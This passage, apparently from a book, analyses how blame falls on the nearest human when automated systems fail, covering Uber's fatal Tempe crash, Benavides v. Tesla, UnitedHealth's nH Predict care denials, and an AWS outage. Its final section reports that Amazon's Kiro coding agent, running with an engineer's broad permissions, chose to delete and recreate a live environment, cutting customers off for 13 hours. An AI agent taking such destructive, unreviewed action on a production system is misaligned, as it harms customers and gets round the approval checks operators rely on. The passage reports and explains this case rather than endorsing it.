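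When DataWorks bid for Detroit's contract, it gave a more specific warning that probe photos might be "unsearchable" without enough correction for angle and lighting. The warning went to the department as a buyer, and would have helped a detective with a dim picture of a man in a hat only if the department had passed it on.

Whether disclaimers also transfer liability is less clear. Neither Williams nor Lipps sued a vendor, but the disclaimers may not be the reason. Both brought federal civil rights claims, which are mainly a remedy against officials and governments and would have been hard to bring against a private software company. The disclaimers more clearly hurt Heck, the detective. Lipps's lawyers cite them as evidence that the limits of facial recognition were well known, which makes it harder for him to argue that he reasonably trusted the match. The same evidence can also hurt the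 city, since its leaders had access to the warnings and had written no policy requiring anyone to follow them.

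## The operator prosecuted after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only seconds to catch an error, whereas the detectives in Detroit and Fargo had weeks to question a match. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Uber had built the driving system and set the terms of her work, so the vendor and the leaders belonged to the same company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

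Elish opens her article on moral crumple zones with this crash. It is a difficult example for her argument because Vasquez was not watching the road.

### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used that class and the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

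| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
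| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around her; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at about 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It did not account for people crossing a road outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified it. Herzberg was walking across the road throughout those five seconds, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, several of them stationary.

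The braking delay was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take hard braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car gave no signal when the second began, so the design relied on the operator to notice the danger herself. Once the second was over, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. Vasquez therefore got her only warning a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

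### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

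Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber and Volvo were also able to resolve the technical conflict between their systems. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its own radars, and Volvo's braking stayed on.

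Uber had also halved the crew of its test cars. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB points out that the second person had provided another pair of eyes and reminded the driver of her duties.

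After that, the main check on operators was a camera facing them. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, so its managers knew before the crash that operators were using their phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

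Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. That may be why nobody considered these decisions together. Each had a practical reason, but they all made the company more reliant on one person staying attentive, and Uber seldom checked whether that person was.

### What Vasquez was doing

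Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled more than 300 feet. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. She also told them that her personal phone was in her purse. But NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said it was on the passenger seat, playing the show, while she looked at a messaging program for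 Uber staff on a work phone on her knee.

By either account, the operator was not looking at the road. The camera had filmed her putting a phone in the centre console before the drive, but the console was out of view, so the video doesn't show what she was looking at. If she was reading work messages, Uber would be partly responsible for the distraction as well as for failing to notice it.

Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much brighter than in the footage from the car's front camera. The footage shows a dark road, with Herzberg visible only about two seconds before the impact, and it seemed at first to support Vasquez, who told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In a police test, an officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle at the edge of the road, from 637 feet away. The NTSB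 calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time. These findings strengthened the case against Vasquez, whereas later findings about the Air France 447 crash moved the blame away from the pilots.

### What the Board called the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a lack of adequate mechanisms "for addressing operators' automation complacency". It attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk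 while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as further factors.

The NTSB's "probable cause" is unrelated to the standard that police must meet for an arrest. The agency investigates accidents to prevent others, and it states that it does not assign fault or blame. It still names the operator first and the company as a contributor, a ranking that doesn't follow from asking what would have prevented the crash. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, but so would Volvo's brakes, if Volvo's simulation is roughly right. Uber's own simulation suggests that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the collision. Each of these failures was a cause in the sense that Herzberg would probably have lived without it, and Vasquez's inattention was simply the one closest to her death.

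### The charges

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. The settlement avoided a lawsuit that could have set a precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car (Fortune, 2018).

The criminal case took much longer. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons and did not discuss whether individual managers might be liable. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Because she had cleared Uber, Maricopa no longer had a conflict of interest, and she sent the case back to its prosecutors, who were now free to charge Vasquez, Uber's employee. This is not evidence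 of bias against Vasquez, but it meant that nobody assessed her conduct and Uber's together.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly putting another person at substantial risk of death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

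At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He said that with no second employee in the car, such a crash was "not a question of if but when".

Arizona law made it easier to charge Vasquez than Uber. It forbids drivers to watch videos at the wheel and requires them to take care not to hit pedestrians, so a prosecutor could point to specific duties that she had broken. The state had almost no safety rules for companies testing self-driving cars with a person inside, and it did not require them to apply for permission. Polk may have had other reasons for not charging Uber, but a company is hard to prosecute for careless testing if nobody has said what careful testing requires. The UK, by contrast, has passed a law to give users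 of self-driving cars immunity for how the car drives.

Headlines also shifted from Uber to the distracted driver within days, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). The article doesn't count the headlines, and experiments on how people assign blame for car crashes are better evidence of a general tendency. Reporters had a good reason to write about the driver once they learned she had been distracted.

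Uber settled with the victim's family, stopped all its road tests for nine months and closed its Tempe operation after Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. Vasquez lost her job when the operation closed, and only she was convicted of a crime.

### The case for blaming her

Many people would say that the prosecutors were right. Vasquez's main task was to watch the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven this route 73 times in automated mode. She knew that Uber prohibited phones, and she could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. She could have done her job by looking up, whereas the clerk in the benefit office had too many files, 200 a day, to examine them properly.

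This objection also applies more generally. Every workplace has flaws, so if an employer's failings excused its staff, no surgeon, pilot or lorry driver could ever be at fault. Strangers such as Herzberg depend on professionals to do their duty even when nobody is watching. Excusing Vasquez would also be unfair to the operators who did the same dull job under the same managers without using their phones.

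*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It is not, but an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to respond. Vasquez did not have that time because she was looking down.

Defenders of Elish's claim can accept all of this and reply that blaming Uber more does not require blaming Vasquez less. Suppose a swimming pool's owner dismisses one of two lifeguards to save money, and the other falls asleep while a child drowns. Neither one's fault excuses the other's, so both can deserve severe blame. On this view, the mistake in Tempe was to hold only Vasquez responsible.

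In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the psychologist James Reason distinguished active errors from latent conditions, a distinction that can describe how the two kinds of fault are related. An active error is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a nurse, and has an almost immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness that designers or managers created earlier, which can remain harmless for years until an active error or some other trigger exposes it.

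The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Elish also discusses, shows the difference. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and this active error turned a minor fault into a major accident. But the control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Replacing the operators would have left these conditions in place.

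In Tempe, looking away was the active error, and Uber's decisions were the latent conditions. Some of those decisions, such as disabling Volvo's automatic braking and delaying Uber's own, made the death more likely once Vasquez had looked away. They increase Uber's responsibility but do little to excuse her, since they did not cause her to look down. If any of Uber's decisions reduce her blame, they are the ones that made her more likely to look away. She worked alone, at night, on a route she had driven dozens of times, in front of a camera whose recordings nobody watched. The NTSB concluded that Uber's safety culture contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction".

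The NTSB uses the term *automation complacency* for the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He attributed both Vasquez's phone use and Uber's decision to remove the second operator to "Automation complacency!" Managers can also grow careless after seeing a system perform well for months, and their carelessness affects the whole fleet.

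Reason's framework helps Vasquez less than it may seem to, because he also separated errors, in which people fail to do what they intended or form a bad plan, from violations, in which they deliberately break a rule. The NTSB called her 26-second look down "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Research on complacency explains why a person who is trying to watch the road gradually stops seeing it, but it explains less well why someone would start a television show before the car has left for the public road. She may have learned from 73 uneventful laps that doing so was safe.

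In his later work, Reason recommended asking whether another person with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the individual will do little to prevent the next accident. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the rule, which suggests that Vasquez was not unusual. But most operators were never caught, and nobody knows how many of them obeyed the rule, because Uber rarely checked. The company's poor monitoring was a cause of the crash, and it also meant that the best evidence of how far Vasquez was to blame was never collected.

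Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents come from combinations of causes, many of them organisational, and that investigators should generally assume operators act in good faith and use their best judgement. That assumption suits the staff at Three Mile Island much better than it suits Vasquez. They also criticise the "Swiss cheese" model popularised by Reason, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes in them and accidents as what happens when the holes line up. They object that the model treats failures as random. The failures in Tempe were not random, because the same company kept removing safeguards and relying on the operator instead.

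The reply therefore works as a criticism of Uber but only partly as a defence of Vasquez. Elish defines a person in a moral crumple zone as having had limited control over the system, and Vasquez had enough control to save Herzberg's life. But her conviction still had the effect Elish describes, because it left the company's decisions without a criminal trial. If the outcome was unjust, it was mainly because Uber was treated so leniently.

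### Benavides v. Tesla

In a later case, a jury had to consider the driver and the manufacturer together. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

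McGee was as plainly inattentive as Vasquez, and he admitted it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Although it had assigned McGee most of the blame, it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million.

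The jury's percentages added up to 100 because it was dividing responsibility for a loss, and each additional dollar that one party pays towards a loss is a dollar that another need not pay. This doesn't mean that blame itself is a fixed sum. Punitive damages, by contrast, depend on how badly the defendant behaved, so Tesla could owe far more in punishment than in compensation while bearing only a third of the responsibility.

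Differences between the two cases partly explain their outcomes. McGee was a private customer, while Vasquez was an employee paid to watch a system that everyone knew was unfinished. Benavides's family and Angulo sued for damages, and a civil jury can assign a share of fault to each party. A criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty, so Vasquez's judge could treat Uber's failings as a reason for a lighter sentence but could not punish Uber. Herzberg's family might have won a verdict like the one in Miami at trial, but they would have given up a quick and certain settlement for years of litigation. Tesla drivers can also face prosecution. NHPR reports that California prosecutors charged a man with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and two people died.

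An appeals court may still overturn the Benavides verdict. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld it, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard. WLF's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) summarises a brief arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

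Florida's attorney general, with support from Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to cap punitive damages at three times the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

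## Care decisions at UnitedHealth and the nH Predict algorithm

NaviHealth manages nursing-home care for health insurers and uses an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long each patient will need to stay. Unlike Vasquez, who had the power to stop the car but was not watching the road, former NaviHealth employees say they could see that patients needed more care, but their managers discouraged them from asking for it. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns NaviHealth and maintains that the estimate is only a guide and that physicians decide when payment ends.

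The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. Most of what the public knows about nH Predict comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, whose 2023 stories were Pulitzer Prize finalists. They obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

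### From an estimate to the end of payment

A case manager, often a licensed therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems into nH Predict, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The algorithm searches a database of 6 million earlier patients for similar people. Within minutes it produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

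An estimate like this can be right on average but wrong for many patients, because some recover more slowly than others who look similar on a form. The database also records how long earlier patients stayed, which may be less than they needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If an insurer stopped paying for a patient too early, the database would show a short stay, and the algorithm would predict short stays for similar patients.

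The case manager follows the patient's progress and collects the medical records. NaviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. A case manager who thinks a patient isn't ready can override the estimate by recommending more days, but a medical director, a physician who works for NaviHealth, makes the final decision. If the medical director refuses further coverage, the patient can appeal, first to an outside contractor and eventually to a judge. Unless an appeal succeeds, the patient must leave or pay for further care.

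Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated she could leave after 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer denied further coverage, a NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose it. The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month show her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. While fighting the denial, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money.

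UnitedHealth had no part in the decision to stop paying for Walter's care, which came before it bought NaviHealth in May 2020. Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth. But even then, a physician's review did not guarantee a separate judgement, since the medical director repeated the algorithm's number as a reason to stop paying.

UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered Dolores Millam, who entered a nursing home in August 2020 after surgery on a broken leg. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm estimated a stay of 15 days, and payment ended a couple of days after that, while staff still needed a mechanical lift to move her. She lost her first two appeals, one of them to an outside contractor that did not work for NaviHealth. A judge then ruled that her treatment, which had cost almost $40,000, should be covered in full. Since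 the outside contractor had also upheld the denial, pressure from an employer is evidently not the only reason that reviewers uphold bad denials.

### The 1% target

According to the internal documents, NaviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%. If the 2023 target had applied to each patient, case managers would have had almost no discretion, whatever their job description said. For Walter, whose projected stay was 16.6 days, a 1% margin would have been about four hours.

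The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101. A case manager could therefore keep one patient for an extra week if others went home early. The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which a patient quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If they were new to the calculation, they made the target easier to meet, so the drop from 3% to 1% may exaggerate how much NaviHealth tightened it. With short stays included, a patient who got worse and went back to hospital after three days would help the case manager meet the target.

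Even for a whole caseload, 1% is a small margin. One case manager had 27 patients. If nH Predict predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and the case manager could exceed it by about four and a half days. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed that margin. At 3%, the margin would be nearly 14 days, almost enough for two such patients.

Luck would also strongly affect whether a case manager met the target. Suppose the estimates are correct on average but are typically off by eight days in either direction for a single patient. Some of these errors cancel out across 27 patients, but the total would still typically be off by about 42 days (8 × √27). A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would then exceed the 1% limit almost half the time. The eight-day figure is invented, but halving it changes the result very little. To meet the target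 reliably, the case manager would have to send some patients home too early.

NaviHealth told STAT that the length-of-stay target is based on company-wide data, is one of several measures, and does not apply to the care of any individual patient. This is reasonable for the company as a whole, because random errors would almost cancel out across many thousands of patients. But a presentation to staff tracked case managers against the target month by month. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said her supervisors held her to it personally. She said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Her dismissal doesn't prove that someone could be fired for missing this target alone, though other former employees also believed so.

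The target discouraged only overrides that lengthened stays, because extra days used up a case manager's margin and early discharges added to it. Case managers also had to justify requests for extra days. Former employees said that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining, and Lynch said her supervisor complained that too many of her patients appealed. These employees say they distrusted many of the estimates but felt pressure to follow them, so the problem was not automation bias, and training them to spot errors would not have solved it.

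Insurers have good reasons to limit nursing-home stays. For decades, some nursing homes kept patients for as long as possible and billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would rather be at home, where they also have a lower risk of infection. One former employee supported the algorithm for these reasons, and several said it helped them understand what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how managers used it. An insurer could question unusually long stays without making the algorithm's estimate the limit, and it could also count an early discharge as a failure if the patient ended up in hospital.

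### Who makes the decision

UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to deny care or encourage employees to do so. It described the tool to STAT as "a guide to help us inform providers, families and other caregivers" about the help a patient may need in the nursing home and afterwards. It says medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, not on the algorithm or a performance goal. NaviHealth says it trains these directors to read all the documents in a case, judges case managers on many factors, and offers to talk to a patient's caregivers before denying payment. Patients who disagree can appeal.

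The company has kept to this position. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a NaviHealth spokesperson said the predictions "are estimates only". NaviHealth's website advertised the technology as a way for health plans to reduce the cost of unnecessary care, according to the same article. After a court ruling in 2025, UnitedHealth repeated that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

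A patient could lose coverage without anyone having decided that she was well enough to leave. The developers only produced an estimate, and the managers only set a target for the average. The case manager knew the patient best but only made a recommendation. Lynch used to tell angry families that she was just a messenger. The medical director had the authority to decide, but relied on a file that someone else had assembled to fit the predicted date. If the case manager recommends a denial because of the target, and the medical director signs it because the case manager has spoken to the patient, each relies on the other and neither has judged whether she still needs care.

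This is the problem of many hands, except that the last person in the chain is a physician with full authority, so on paper, the physician always made the decision. The physician really made it only if they looked at the patient's condition and were prepared to approve more care.

The evidence about the medical directors is thin and mixed. In 2021, case managers in at least two states complained that a physician had ended coverage for seriously ill patients whom they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". That remark was about one physician, and a senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaints. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said NaviHealth's physicians seemed to know little about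 his patients when he called to argue for their care. But he also said he often changed their minds, so at least some were willing to decide for themselves.

UnitedHealth could test whether its medical directors defer to the algorithm by giving them a sample of old files with the estimate, the target date and the case manager's recommendation removed. If they reached the same decisions as before, that would be good evidence that they don't defer to it. If they approved many more days, their signatures on the original denials would be much weaker evidence of independent judgment.

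### Who has been blamed and sued

Patients and reporters have mostly blamed the company rather than its frontline staff. Gene Lokken's estate and several other patients or their families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 and want to represent everyone in the same position. The named defendants are UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and NaviHealth. The suit also lists 50 unnamed defendants who, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), do not exist. It names no case manager, no medical director and none of the executives who ran NaviHealth when the target became stricter.

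Families screamed at case managers, and Lynch lost her job. She says she lost it partly because she would not disregard patients' needs to meet targets. That differs from a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure. If Lynch is right, the company penalised her for exercising the judgement that its public defence relies on.

UnitedHealth has tried to place responsibility on others, but not on its own physicians. It argued that the patients should have sued the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees Medicare, and in a *Joint Status Report* (2025) it reserved the argument that they had "sued the wrong party". Like Fargo's, its latest answer includes the routine defence that any injuries were at least partly the fault of the patients or third parties. Blaming its medical directors would make little sense, because the company's main defence is that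 they made the decisions properly.

Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected the argument about the Secretary in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them, but he let the patients continue with the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. If the patients can prove that an algorithm made those decisions, the company broke its promise. Green warns that human oversight protects organisations from blame, but the remaining claims against UnitedHealth are based on its promise of that oversight.

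The patients also allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was inaccurate, because over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. The company disputes this and says that some of the data appears to cover other insurers too. Even if the figure is correct, it isn't the algorithm's error rate, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The complaint also alleges that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. On those numbers, patients would challenge 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, so appeals would correct almost none of the mistakes.

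For some patients, winning an appeal brought only a few more days. A former case manager told STAT that NaviHealth nearly always issued another denial at the next review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from meningitis. NaviHealth said repeated denials can have good reasons, such as the installation of a ramp the patient needed at home. The lawsuit similarly alleges endless denials. Tunheim excused the patients from completing Medicare's appeals process partly because of this allegation, which he had to assume was true at that stage of the case.

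In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that could show who really made the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for case managers and medical directors, as well as documents on the AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. It had objected that identifying everyone involved in the denials would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that it must instead name those involved in the denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

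The order also cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. According to the court's summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the algorithm caused the increase, because NaviHealth's staff also worked under internal rules that restricted approvals for whole groups of patients. Executives could have tightened those rules without any algorithm.

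The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions, and it has not certified the case as a class action. In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients had until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses.

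### Laws that require a physician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an algorithm, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Tools that insurers use in these reviews may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law probably does not protect people in Medicare Advantage plans, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for those plans.

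Since January 2024, federal rules for these plans have required insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a predicted length of stay "alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending care, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. A judge had already held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily therapy.

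A law that requires a physician to make the decision adds little where a physician already signs every denial. Walter, for example, lost her coverage after a physician's review. Such a law can stop an insurer from removing the physician later to save money, and it gives regulators a clear rule to enforce against insurers that have already done so. But it also strengthens UnitedHealth's current defence, because the company can say that it followed the law and that a physician made the decision.

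Involving a physician can make approval harder to get. Until November 2023, NaviHealth barred its frontline clinicians from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents and required them to send these requests to a physician. One current and one former employee told STAT that the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth denied this and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. It later dropped the restriction and said frontline staff could handle more of the cases.

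The requirement to consider the individual patient is more useful, because a physician who signs every form can still violate it. To enforce it, regulators would need to know how long the physician spent on a file and what the file contained. They would also need penalties large enough to matter, and STAT reports that Medicare's fines are usually too small to affect an insurer's finances. A ban on judging staff by how closely they follow the estimate would be easier to check, because managers have to tell staff what the target is. It would also apply to the managers who set the target, who can currently comply with a physician-decision law without changing it.

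## Amazon's "user error" explanation for an outage involving its AI coding agent

nH Predict only produces an estimate, and somebody at the insurer has to act on it. A coding agent carries out the action itself. Given a task such as repairing a fault, it works out the steps, edits files and runs commands, while the engineer who started it approves some of those steps or none. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, reportedly let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and customers lost access to it for 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was "user error".

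### How an agent gets permission to act

Two separate controls limit what a coding agent can do. *Access rights* determine what an account may read, change or delete. An agent often works through the account of the engineer who runs it, so if that engineer can delete a customer database, the agent can too. *Approval prompts*, when enabled, provide a small amount of human oversight by requiring the engineer to accept or refuse each proposed command before the agent runs it.

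Narrow access rights block a destructive command even when the engineer approves it. With broad rights, the approval prompt may be the only protection, and it depends on the attention of someone who may already have approved dozens of harmless commands that day.

Kiro's *Privacy & Security*, a public documentation page from July 2025, describes the default settings five months before the outage. Kiro started in Autopilot mode, which let it create, change and delete files without asking each time. It could also run nine read-only commands, such as listing files, but needed approval for any other command that the user hadn't added to a trusted list. Users could switch to Supervised mode to approve the agent's changes themselves. A May 2026 edition of Kiro's *Privacy and security* warns that this mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control", since the agent has the same access in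 both modes. These pages are for customers, and Amazon's own engineers may have used different settings.

### The 13-hour interruption

The Financial Times first reported the outage's cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed the Kiro agent to make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, software and settings on which a service runs. Deleting and rebuilding one can be a sensible way to repair a test system that nobody is using, but doing so on a live system cuts customers off until the rebuild is finished.

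AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable". The earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool. Amazon's review of the December outage is internal, so the public account of what Kiro did comes from unnamed employees.

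### Amazon's reply

Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer had contacted Amazon about the problem. The company argued that the same thing could happen "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action".

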